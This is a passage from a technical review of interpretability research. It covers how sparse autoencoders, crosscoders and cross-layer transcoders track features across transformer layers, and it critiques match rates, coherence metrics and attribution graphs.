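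where the wₖ are the decoder columns of an earlier dictionary, all of length one. They did this for three dictionaries, trained on the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. If only the earlier stream contains a close match, the layer probably passed the feature along. A close match only in a sublayer's output suggests a new feature. Close matches in both suggest that the layer processed a feature already present. Linking the best matches over many layers gives a "flow graph". Between layers 14 and 15, matching each latent to its nearest neighbour also predicted activations better than the one-to-one pairing did.

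This comes closer to separating features that persist from those that later layers write again, because it examines what each layer adds. But a high score only means that a sublayer's dictionary contains a similar direction. The sublayer may not have written that direction on the token in question. Laptev and colleagues therefore checked which matched latents were active together on web text, children's stories, mathematics and code. The largest group overall had no active predecessor, and such latents were common in layers 0 to 5 of Gemma 2 2B. From about layer 16, the share with a predecessor only in the earlier residual stream rose. After layer 18, the share with one only in the MLP output fell. Later layers therefore seem to create fewer new features.

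The researchers then removed predecessors at layers 6, 12 and 18 to see whether the target latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. Where the target had active predecessors in both the stream and a sublayer, removing one of them weakened it less, and switching it off usually required removing them all. We would expect this result if the layer adds to a feature already present, but it doesn't show whether the layer was responding to that feature, as in amplification, or writing independently.

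The length of a chain depends on the similarity cut-off for a match. One flow graph traces a particle-physics latent at layer 24 back through themes that shift from experiments to measurement to gauge theory. At layer 7, the similarity is 0.30 to the previous stream and 0.82 to an MLP latent. At layer 17, the values are 0.48 and 0.79. In some experiments, Laptev and colleagues cut their graphs wherever similarity to the previous stream fell below 0.5, which would break this chain at both layers, while a cut-off of 0.25 would keep both links.

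A strict cut-off at each step doesn't guarantee that the two ends of a chain resemble each other. A cosine of 0.7 allows a turn of about 46 degrees, so after two steps the direction can be perpendicular to the original. Tracing a latent for London back from layer 12 led to latents about fashion. Laptev and colleagues regard these as real predecessors of the London latent, since earlier researchers had found that steering strongly with it produces text about fashion and exhibitions. Even so, it would be wrong to call the chain a single persistent feature.

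### Match rates by depth and threshold

Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as passed through if a latent at the next layer had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 with it. By this standard, more than half of the latents in GPT-2 small appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80 percent did in later layers. Some lasted much longer. One chain of latents for "panic" ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers.

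Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied the same GPT-2 dictionaries but matched latents by direction, with a cosine threshold of only 0.3. They found no layer-1 match for 86.8 percent of layer-0 latents. At the next step, only 16 percent had no match, and in later layers 60 to 70 percent persisted. In Gemma 2 2B, the share without a match was 82.8 percent at the first step, 51.9 percent at the second and under 5 percent later on.

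For the later layers of one model, with the same dictionaries, the share of latents that continue is either about 20 percent or 60 to 70 percent, depending on the rule and threshold. The correlation threshold of 0.95 is so strict that it excludes a latent that becomes slightly more specialised. Balcells and colleagues saw several that did, such as a general latent for "evidence" followed two layers later by one for evidence in court. The cosine threshold of 0.3 is very lenient. According to Cho and colleagues, it is three times the average for random pairs, but the best of 24,576 candidates will score well above that average anyway.

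The sharp break after layer 0 probably reflects a real change in the model. These GPT-2 dictionaries take the residual stream just before each layer as input, and at layer 0 that is only the embedding. The first layer can then rewrite a word's representation in new directions. The "panic" latent at layer 0 had a correlation of 0.97 with its successor, so at least some latents keep firing on the same words across this break.

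A latent may also seem to end because the next layer's SAE has no latent for the same feature. Balcells and colleagues tested for this using the next SAE's error, the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. If the feature were still present but unrepresented, the error should contain more of the feature's direction when the earlier latent was strongly active. They found no evidence of this, and suggest that the missing features may have split or merged. The test cannot detect a feature that the next SAE reconstructs by combining several latents.

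### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues avoided having to match features between layers by training a single SAE on all the layers of a model. Their multi-layer SAE takes one layer's activation at a time, unlike a crosscoder, which takes several layers' activations together. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore supplies 24,000 training examples in a 24-layer model, and any latent can fire at any layer. For the main comparison they used Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and 32 latents active at a time. They divided each reconstruction error by the variance of the activations so that layers with larger norms would not dominate the training loss. These SAEs left 8 to 11 percent of the variance unexplained, comparable to single-layer SAEs.

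Lawson and colleagues expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay active at later ones, because the residual stream carries the outputs of earlier layers forward and activations at adjacent layers are similar. Over 10 million tokens, most latents fired at several layers. On a single prompt, though, most were active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token.

To measure this, they turned the activations of latent j on token t into a distribution over layers:

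P(L = ℓ | J = j, T = t) = zⱼ(t, ℓ) / Σ zⱼ(t, ℓ′)

where zⱼ(t, ℓ) is the latent's activation at layer ℓ, and the sum runs over all layers ℓ′. If the latent fires at a single layer, the variance of L is zero. Two ratios compare the average spread at different levels:

pooled ratio = E[Var(L | J)] / Var(L)

single-token ratio = E[Var(L | J, T)] / E[Var(L | J)]

The pooled ratio was between 54 and 88 percent, and broadly rose with model size. Most of the total variance over layers therefore lies within individual latents, and which latent fired explains only the remaining 12 to 46 percent. The single-token ratio was about 1 to 10 percent. According to the abstract, the pooled variance is about two orders of magnitude greater than the single-token variance, which fits the 1 percent figure, but at 10 percent the difference is one order of magnitude.

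A simple calculation shows how far this is from the original expectation. If a latent in a 24-layer model switched on at a random layer for each token and stayed on at constant strength through the last layer, the single-token ratio would be about 59 percent. The ratio would be 100 percent if the latent always switched on at the same layer.

Even so, a ratio of 10 percent is compatible with spans of several layers. If activity is spread evenly over 24 layers, the total variance is about 48. With a pooled ratio of 80 percent, a single-token ratio of 1 percent then corresponds to equal activity at two or three neighbouring layers, and 10 percent to nearly seven. Because variance depends on squared distance, a few long runs mixed with many single-layer activations would give the same averages. The plots for single prompts look more like this mixture.

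Using more latents raises the pooled ratio but lowers two other measures of spread, the entropy of the distributions and the number of layers at which a latent is regularly active. It is therefore unclear whether larger dictionaries contain more features that span several layers.

### Could a drifting feature hop between latents?

Drift in a feature's direction could instead explain the short activations. If the direction changes between layers, one latent may represent the feature at layer 5, another at layer 6 and a third at layer 7. Each latent would look local even though the feature spans all three layers.

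Lawson and colleagues looked for near-duplicate latents by comparing the decoder directions of all pairs. They used two controls: a set of random directions, and a smaller set of random directions copied once per layer with noise added. The copies produced a second peak at a cosine of about 0.5. The real latents were only slightly more similar to each other than random directions were, and few pairs had large cosines compared with the copied set. In Pythia-1.4B, the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.18, an angle of about 80 degrees.

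This is evidence against a dictionary full of slightly rotated copies, but not against copies rotated by larger angles. It also doesn't consider at which layers the latents switch on and off. A more direct test would check whether the same second latent reliably switches on at layer 6 when one latent switches off after layer 5.

Another test is to train on activations translated by the tuned lens, which corrects for drift. If drift were breaking up long activations, latents should then stay active across more layers. The single-token spread increased relative to the pooled spread, and the plots showed modestly more activity at several layers. But the pooled ratio fell to between 37 and 41 percent. Because the pooled spread is the denominator of the single-token ratio, a smaller pooled spread would raise that ratio even if no latent stayed active across more layers. Lawson and colleagues had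 expected a clearer effect and describe the overall picture as qualitatively similar. Drift may explain some of the short activations, but there is little evidence that it explains most of them.

A persistent feature can also drop out of the 32 active latents as the residual stream grows. But this happens gradually, so on its own it should end a run after some layers and would not usually shorten it to a single layer.

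### Disagreement between dictionaries at the same layer

The lowest match rates come from models of biology. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained an SAE at each of the 18 layers of Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity in single cells. With a cosine threshold of 0.7, only 2 to 3 percent of latents matched a latent at the adjacent layer. Of the 4,608 latents at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, 10 at layer 8 and none from layer 12 onwards.

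Matching latents by activation gave nearly the opposite impression. For pairs of layers five or six apart, 97.4 to 99.8 percent of latents had at least one partner that fired with them more than eight times as often as chance would predict. The best partner typically reached about a hundred times chance. This is strong evidence that the two latents are related, but not that they represent the same feature. If the partner fires on 0.1 percent of all tokens, then at a hundred times chance it fires on only 10 percent of the tokens where the first latent fires. In one such pair, one latent was for mTORC1, which regulates cell growth, and the other was for autophagy, a process that mTORC1 helps to control.

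Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer rebuilds its biological features at every layer. But Geneformer has a residual stream, so what earlier layers add to it should persist unless later layers cancel it. Each layer's sparse autoencoder may instead divide much the same content into different features.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn different features even when they are trained on identical activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and used the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. They paired the latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent were shared.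 For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of latents appeared in only one.

Match rates between layers should be compared with the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds. Suppose two dictionaries for one layer share 42 percent of their latents, and dictionaries for adjacent layers share 40 percent. The second figure is almost what one would find if the features had not changed between layers, so it is not evidence that most of them end. Failed matches also accumulate when a feature is followed through a chain of layers. If each match failed 58 percent of the time, independently, only about 1 percent of chains would last five steps. Real chains should last longer, because the latents shared between seeds tend to be the same ones each time.

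However, no single baseline suits every study, because agreement between seeds fell with more latents and with more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with ordinary ReLU activations and an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Geneformer's rate of 2 to 3 percent is far below both of the language-model figures above, so random starting weights may not fully explain the low rate, but the proper comparison would be between two dictionaries for the same Geneformer layer.

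Match rates for Gemma 2 may be too high because every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose, who learned this from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, think the success of SAE Match probably depends on it. The analyses by Laptev and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues also used Gemma Scope. The shared seed could have led the dictionaries to divide the activations in similar ways, producing more matches than independent training would. It did not simply keep corresponding latents in the same positions, since Balagansky and colleagues found large errors when they compared latents by index without reordering them.

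*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) offers a partial explanation for why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents. Latents that reappear under different seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually, but often belong to a low-dimensional subspace that every SAE recovers but splits into different latents. For example, one dictionary might represent a three-dimensional subspace with three perpendicular latents, while another has a latent midway between them. That latent's cosine with each of the three is 0.58, so a matching threshold of 0.7 would reject it even though it lies in the same subspace.

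Comparing subspaces avoids this problem but also gives puzzling results. Cho and colleagues measured how closely the 50 main directions of dictionaries from adjacent layers aligned, on a scale from 0 to 1. In later layers of GPT-2 small, the alignment was above 0.9, even though 30 to 40 percent of individual latents had no match. This would make sense if the dictionaries divide a common space differently. In later layers of Gemma 2 2B, the average alignment was only 0.51, yet more than 95 percent of latents had a match. The low cosine threshold and the shared seed may both have raised the match rate.

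## Crosscoders: one dictionary for several layers

With a separate dictionary at each layer, the number of layers a feature is measured to span depends on the matching rule, the threshold and even the random seed. A crosscoder makes matching unnecessary because it computes a single list of latents from the activations of several layers at the same token, and reconstructs all of those activations from that list. A latent for "French" is active or inactive for the whole set of layers, and its weights show how strongly it appears at each layer and in which direction.

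A crosscoder latent can have a different direction at each layer, which is the main difference from the multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues. That SAE matches features across layers by their direction, whereas a crosscoder matches them by whether they occur on the same data, as Lindsey and colleagues explain in the study that introduced the method. A single latent can therefore represent a feature that rotates on its way through the model, but it can also wrongly merge two different features that always occur together.

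### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let a(ℓ) be the activation vector at layer ℓ for one token. The crosscoder computes

z = ReLU(Σ E(ℓ)·a(ℓ) + b)

â(ℓ) = D(ℓ)·z + c(ℓ)

where the sum runs over the layers and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Every layer has its own encoder matrix E(ℓ) and decoder matrix D(ℓ), but they all share the list z. Column i of D(ℓ), written dᵢ(ℓ), is the direction of latent i at layer ℓ, and the length of that column is the latent's decoder norm there. Training minimises

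Σ ‖a(ℓ) − â(ℓ)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ · (‖dᵢ(1)‖ + … + ‖dᵢ(L)‖)

The penalty includes the decoder norms because training could otherwise shrink every zᵢ and lengthen the decoder columns to compensate. That would lower the penalty without making the description any sparser.

The penalty adds the norms of the layers separately, which makes a crosscoder's loss comparable to that of separate SAEs for each layer. An alternative is to treat a latent's columns as one long vector and use its norm, √(‖dᵢ(1)‖² + … + ‖dᵢ(L)‖²). For a latent with norm 1 at each of nine layers, the sum is 9 and the joint norm is 3. Nine single-layer latents with norm 1 would add up to 9 under either rule. With the joint norm, merging them into one latent would therefore cut the penalty by two-thirds, and a crosscoder would get a lower loss than nine SAEs even if it described no layer any better.

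The sum also allows for latents specific to one layer. If a latent has norm 1 at its main layer, adding norm 0.3 at a second layer raises the sum by 0.3 but the joint norm by only about 0.04. Lindsey and colleagues prefer the joint norm when neither comparability nor layer-specific latents matter, because it reaches a given error with fewer active latents across the whole model.

Much of the evidence about this penalty comes from crosscoders that compare models instead of layers. For example, *Crosscoding Through Time* and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* apply crosscoders to snapshots of a model at different stages of training.

 

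*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) takes all its activations from one layer, so the latents show when in training a feature appears but not which layers it spans. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares a latent's decoder norms between training snapshots, as others compare them between layers. The results about the penalty itself also apply to crosscoders trained on several layers, because the loss has the same form in both uses.

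Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that the sum encourages latents with a large norm in only one of two models, and that the joint norm doesn't produce such latents. But the sum can also make a feature look more local than it is. If a latent's activation is 1 whenever its feature is present, and the feature has strength s at some layer, the best decoder norm w minimises (s − w)² + λw, so it is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.8 and true strengths of 0.3, 1, 2, 1 and 0.3 at five layers, the learned norms are 0, 0.6, 1.6, 0.6 and 0, so the feature appears to span three layers instead of five. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, report that this loss can similarly make a concept look new in a fine-tuned model when the base model already had it.

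A small dictionary creates a bias in the opposite direction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a latent shared by two models incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is twice as large. Training therefore favours shared latents when latents are scarce. Latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired on seemingly unrelated text. With 18 layers, a latent that serves all of them could have up to 18 times the net benefit, so a small crosscoder probably over-represents features that span many layers.

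### Which layers a latent may read

The crosscoder above is acausal, meaning that each latent reads every layer, including layers after the ones it helps reconstruct. This is fine for describing activations but misleading for tracing computation. In the earlier analogy, a model represents Copenhagen in early layers and derives Denmark later. A latent for Denmark, detected from the later layers, can still have a sizeable decoder norm at the early ones because its activity predicts that Copenhagen is present there.

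In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. If a latent at layer 10 depends on what a layer-1 latent contributes to layer 10, a researcher can attribute the effect directly to the layer-1 latent, without tracing it through copies at the layers in between. However, the decoder at layer 10 combines what persisted from layer 1 with what the intervening layers added on the same tokens.

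Each latent in a strictly causal crosscoder reads from one point in the model and helps predict only what the model computes after that point. In a cross-layer transcoder, for example, each latent reads the residual stream before an MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Those outputs contain only what the MLPs add to the residual stream, so the transcoder does not have to predict a vector that merely persists there. Crosscoders of this kind cannot capture what attention computes.

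Lindsey and colleagues found that weakly causal crosscoders needed slightly more compute to reach a given loss than per-layer SAEs, and slightly less than acausal crosscoders. The weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal ones. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* includes weakly causal crosscoders for Gemma models, trained on four layers of the residual stream. Because they cover so few layers, they are of little use for studying what happens between one layer and the next.

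### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained one acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. They scaled each layer's activations so that every layer contributed about equally to the loss, used the same λ throughout, and chose the best dictionary size for each compute budget.

A crosscoder with F latents takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with F latents each, or 18F in total. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss. The crosscoder had a clearer advantage when Lindsey and colleagues counted the active latents needed to describe the whole model at once, since it does not need a separate latent for the same feature at every layer.

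The result is good evidence that adjacent layers contain a lot of redundant structure, but only in the sense that activity at different layers is linearly correlated. Persistence, amplification and joint writing all produce such correlations. Clustering ordinary SAE latents might in principle recover the same structure, though Lindsey and colleagues expected randomness in SAE training to make this difficult. Paulo and Belrose later found low agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, which suggests that this expectation was right.

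They also tried to save compute by restricting each latent to a window of K consecutive layers. The loss changed roughly linearly as K went from 1 (separate SAEs) to 18 (the full crosscoder), and no window size stood out as the best compromise. If most features spanned about five layers, the improvement should have levelled off near K = 5. It didn't, so the spans apparently vary widely in length.

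### Norms that fade and directions that drift

In a random sample of 50 latents, most had decoder norms that peaked at one layer and were smaller before and after it. The norms sometimes fell suddenly, which indicates a local feature, but more often they faded gradually. Many latents had substantial norms at most or even all layers.

We would expect a feature that simply persists across layers to fade after its peak, because Lindsey and colleagues normalised the activations, and an unchanged vector shrinks relative to a growing residual stream.

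A gradual rise before the peak needs another explanation, since a single write would appear all at once. Lindsey and colleagues thought the rise could come from cross-layer superposition or from amplification, and that circuit analysis would be needed to tell the two apart. Decoder norms show how much of a feature is present at each layer but not why each layer added its part. In an acausal crosscoder, the early part of the rise may also belong to a different feature that tends to precede this one, as a Copenhagen feature precedes a Denmark feature.

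Lindsey and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the directions of each latent's decoder columns at different layers. One latent kept a fairly stable direction wherever its norm was appreciable, while another had a large norm throughout the model but changed direction rapidly. Most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the residual stream does not just passively relay these features.

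Their conclusion holds for the latents as a whole, since scaling a vector never rotates it and persistence alone would give a cosine of 1. But the original write may still be present. A decoder column is the direction that best fits the activations on the tokens where the latent is active, whatever those activations contain. Suppose layer 3 writes 2 units along d, and layer 6 adds 2 units along a perpendicular direction e on the same tokens. The addition turns the column by 45 degrees, although the vector from layer 3 is still there in full.

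The crosscoder designs described so far do not always show which features persist unchanged and which ones later layers modify, although Barez and colleagues write that crosscoders do. A feature's direction can stay the same across layers either because the feature persists unchanged or because later layers amplify it. The norms distinguish these cases only if we know how fast the rest of the residual stream is growing.

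Lindsey and colleagues also trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes. They looked for groups of layers that tended to share latents. When they divided the layers into four groups, one group roughly covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the later layers. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a third group, and those of the two larger models formed the fourth. So features seem to be shared mostly within broad bands of depth, and the middle band seems to change most with model size. Lindsey and colleagues describe this analysis as very preliminary.

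### The stream before an MLP and the output after it

One of the smaller experiments by Lindsey and colleagues comes closer to separating features that persist in the residual stream from features that a layer newly writes. Its crosscoder covered two sites, the residual stream just before an MLP and the output that the MLP adds to the stream. The encoder read only the first site, while the decoder reconstructed both. For each latent, they calculated the share of its decoder norm at the MLP's output.

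The latents fell into three groups. Some appeared only in the stream before the MLP, so the MLP wrote nothing for them, as we would expect of a feature that persists through the layer. Others appeared only in the MLP's output and were newly computed. The rest appeared in both, so the MLP wrote something on tokens where the feature was already present.

The encoder also shows which existing latents contribute to each newly computed one. The size of each contribution is the dot product of the new latent's encoder vector and the existing latent's decoder vector, multiplied by the existing latent's activation. One new latent responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs each responded to one such word in particular contexts. Together they form a small multi-step circuit that combines specific features into a more abstract one.

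Latents present in both the residual stream and the MLP output are relevant to amplification. If the MLP strengthens a feature, its output should point in the same direction as the feature already in the stream. Among latents with 30 to 70 percent of their norm in the MLP output, the two directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass many features through without nonlinear changes but write them in a different direction, which would explain the mismatch. Where the directions agree, the MLP may be amplifying the feature, or it may be responding to something else that occurs on the same tokens.

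### Norm coherence and functional coherence

A large decoder norm at a layer means that the latent helps to rebuild that layer, but the layer may not influence whether the latent is active. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately in *fmxcoders*. They trained crosscoders on eight consecutive layers from the middle of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, here an average of 64 per token.

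Norm coherence uses the decoder:

norm coherence of latent i = Σ ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖ / max ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖

Functional coherence uses the latent's response when a layer is missing. Let zᵢ be the latent's normal activation, and let zᵢ(−ℓ) be its activation when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer ℓ. Then

Sᵢ(ℓ) = average of |zᵢ − zᵢ(−ℓ)| / (zᵢ + ε)

functional coherence of latent i = Σ Sᵢ(ℓ) / max Sᵢ(ℓ)

where ε = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. Both measures run from 1, if a single layer accounts for everything, to 8, if all eight layers count equally.

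For example, a latent might have decoder norms of 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 across eight layers. Its norm coherence is the sum of these norms divided by the largest, or 7.0/1 = 7.0. If masking one layer reduces the latent's activation by 80 percent, masking either of two others reduces it by 10 percent, and masking any of the remaining five has no effect, its functional coherence is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1)/0.8 = 1.25. The latent therefore belongs to almost all the layers by norm coherence, but to little more than one by functional coherence.

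Real latents showed much the same gap. In Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoder's average norm coherence was above 7, but its functional coherence averaged only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to learn cross-layer features.

### Shared factors and masked layers

They attribute this failure to two properties of the standard design. It doesn't link a latent's weights across layers, and its loss doesn't discourage a latent from relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, changes both properties.

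The first change is to factorise the weights. The encoder matrices of all eight layers form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, whose entry E[j, i, ℓ] connects coordinate j of layer ℓ to latent i. A "tensor ring" builds each entry from three small matrices:

E[j, i, ℓ] = trace(Aⱼ · Bᵢ · C(ℓ))

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. There is one matrix A for each coordinate, one B for each latent and one C for each layer. All the latents share the same eight C matrices. Adjusting a shared matrix during training therefore changes the weights of many latents and layers together. The decoder has its own factorisation.

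The second change masks layers during training. For every token, each layer has a probability p of being replaced with zeros, but the crosscoder must still rebuild all eight original activations. With p = 0.05, at least one layer is missing for about a third of tokens. A latent that relies on a single layer fails whenever that layer is missing, but one that draws on several can still respond.

In Pythia-410M, combining the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence, while neither had much effect alone. The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error, followed by the average F1 score on six text-classification tasks, using only the best latent for each task. F1 combines precision and recall, and higher is better. The errors are comparable only within a row.

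| Model | Per-layer SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Fmxcoder, no masking | Fmxcoder, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.53 / 65.7 | 0.64 / 67.6 | 0.32 / 78.3 | 0.33 / 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 65.0 | 0.05 / 47.4 | 0.03 / 74.3 | 0.03 / 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 / 64.6 | 0.31 / 47.0 | 0.22 / 78.4 | 0.23 / 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58 / 64.8 | 3.29 / 51.2 | 2.03 / 81.9 | 2.07 / 73.0 |

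Fmxcoders have lower errors than standard crosscoders on every model, and higher F1 scores than both standard crosscoders and per-layer SAEs. Their error is lower than that of per-layer SAEs on GPT-2 small, about equal on the two Pythia models and higher on Gemma.

The factorisation seems to help mainly by improving training. In Pythia-410M, each B matrix has 302 × 27 = 8,154 entries, and a latent in a standard crosscoder has 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 encoder weights, so an individual latent loses very little freedom. Multiplying out the factors of a trained fmxcoder also gives a standard crosscoder with exactly the same latents and errors, so the standard design can represent the better solution, but training did not find it.

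The better F1 scores also do not come from spreading latents over more layers. Masking raises functional coherence, but it lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points on all four models. In further runs on Pythia-410M, raising p from 0 to 0.1 increased average functional coherence from about 2 to 4 and left the error almost unchanged, but lowered F1 by up to 14 points. Reducing the number of parameters to an eighth had little effect on coherence, though it more than doubled the error.

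Demou and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify each latent as representing a meaning or a surface pattern such as punctuation. The masked fmxcoders had between 3 and 13 times as many "semantic" latents as the standard crosscoders. In Pythia-410M, the number of semantic latents rose from 128 to 1,324, but the number of surface latents also rose, from 3,184 to 9,074, so much of the gain came from having more latents that GPT-4o-mini could classify. The comparison leaves out fmxcoders without masking, so it cannot show whether the gain comes from wider reading or just from better training.

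### What functional coherence measures

A gap between the two measures does not necessarily indicate a failure. A persistent feature is present at all eight layers, so the decoder must reconstruct it at all eight, but the encoder can detect it by reading any one of them. In weakly causal crosscoders, the extreme case, each latent reads only one layer, so its functional coherence is always 1, no matter how many layers the feature spans.

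The examples from Gemma fit this reading. One latent that responds to digits has a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8. The crosscoder detects the digit at one layer but uses that information to reconstruct most of the others. A latent for US states and cities has a functional coherence of 6.9 and a norm coherence of 6.7. Demou and colleagues see such pairs as evidence that coherent latents detect concepts and the others detect surface patterns. That may well be true of these crosscoders, but it doesn't mean that "this token is a digit" is a local feature of Gemma.

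High functional coherence is also poor evidence that several layers build a feature together. For example, a latent might read direction d with equal weight at layers 3 to 6 in the four cases from earlier. Under persistence, where only one layer wrote the feature, the readings are 2, 2, 2 and 2. Masking any layer removes a quarter of the activation, so the functional coherence is 4, the maximum for four layers. Cross-layer superposition gives readings of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and a lower score of 5/2 = 2.5. Amplification also scores lower, at 5.5/2 = 2.75. If the latent reads only layer 6, the score is 1 in every case.

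Masking during training makes the measure even harder to interpret, because it trains latents to tolerate the loss of a layer, and functional coherence tests how they respond to that loss. The increase from 2 to 4 shows that the information is available at several layers, since otherwise the latents could not have learned to read it there, but a persistent feature's information would also be available at several layers.

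The measurement itself has two problems. Replacing a layer with zeros also removes the mean vector that all tokens share, so a latent can appear to depend on a layer when the encoder was only using that mean as a constant offset. Replacing the layer with its mean would avoid this. The formula also averages over all tokens, including those on which the latent is inactive. If masking a layer raises the latent's activation from 0 to 1 on such a token, the relative change is 1/10⁻⁸, or 100 million. If the formula is applied as written, one such token among the 10 million in the test set adds 10 to the average, while a token on which masking only weakens the latent adds at most one ten-millionth. The layer whose removal most often switches the latent on would then dominate the score. Averaging only over tokens on which the latent is already active would fix this.

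The experiments are also narrow. All of them used eight sites in the middle of a model, so a feature that spans eight layers and one that spans twenty can have the same norm coherence. The main results come from a single training run for each design and model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity rule. Demou and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave open how fmxcoders would behave over a model's full depth.

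### From one layer's reconstruction to the next

A crosscoder describes the activations at each layer, but not the computation that leads from one layer to the next. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to measure what this leaves out. The method runs the model's next layer on the crosscoder's reconstruction of one layer, then compares the result with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer. If the latents alone explained the computation, their individual effects would add up to the next layer's reconstruction.

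In practice, latents interact, because an MLP neuron responds nonlinearly to the total of its inputs. The study trained an acausal crosscoder on 17 sites in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. For a typical neuron and token, the strongest latent made up only about 30 percent of the summed absolute contributions to the neuron's input. Keeping only that latent at each neuron preserved about 10 percent of the performance with all the latents. When training also penalized the weaker contributions, keeping only the strongest latent preserved 63 percent.

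Even with all the latents in place, the reconstructions became much less faithful with depth. The study found that they recovered more than 90 percent of the model's performance in the first layer and 13 percent in the last, relative to setting the layer's activity to zero. A latent that spans this whole model may therefore describe the early layers well but the last layers poorly.

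## Cross-layer transcoders and the circuits drawn from them

A crosscoder describes which features are present at each layer. Researchers use transcoders, which imitate the MLPs, to describe how the model computes those features. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) predicts one MLP's output from its input, while each latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also helps predict the outputs of later MLPs. Since neither kind has to reproduce vectors that merely persist in the residual stream, transcoders should be better than residual-stream crosscoders at distinguishing features that persist from features that several layers write repeatedly.

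### How a CLT replaces the MLPs

Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream that the MLP of layer ℓ reads, and y(ℓ) the output it adds. The CLT computes a set of latents at each layer,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

and predicts each MLP's output from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

A PLT has only the last term. A CLT needs a separate decoder matrix for every pair of layers, so a CLT for a 36-layer model has 666 decoder matrices, while a set of PLTs has 36.

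Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs to minimise

Σ ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c·‖dᵢ‖·aᵢ)

where the first sum runs over layers and the second over latents. The vector dᵢ joins all of latent i's decoder vectors end to end, and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active latent costs about λ whether it writes to one layer or to seventeen. Seventeen strongly active latents that each write to one layer would cost about 17λ. Training therefore rewards the CLT for merging writes that occur together, even if the model's layers produce them separately.

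Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

Replacing all the MLPs' outputs with the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model, in which attention runs as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on prompts where the 18-layer model had predicted the right token with less than 80 percent confidence. The replacement model's most likely token matched the original's in about 50 percent of cases, more often than with PLTs. The errors compound because each layer's input is distorted by earlier predictions.

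### From latents to an attribution graph

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct those errors by building a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, which give the weight each token places on the others, and the factors by which layer normalisation rescales the stream.
2. Replace each MLP with the CLT's prediction plus an error term, the fixed vector y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ) for that layer and token.
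3. Hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their recorded values.

On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original because the error terms supply whatever the CLT missed. The two models can still respond differently if a researcher changes something.

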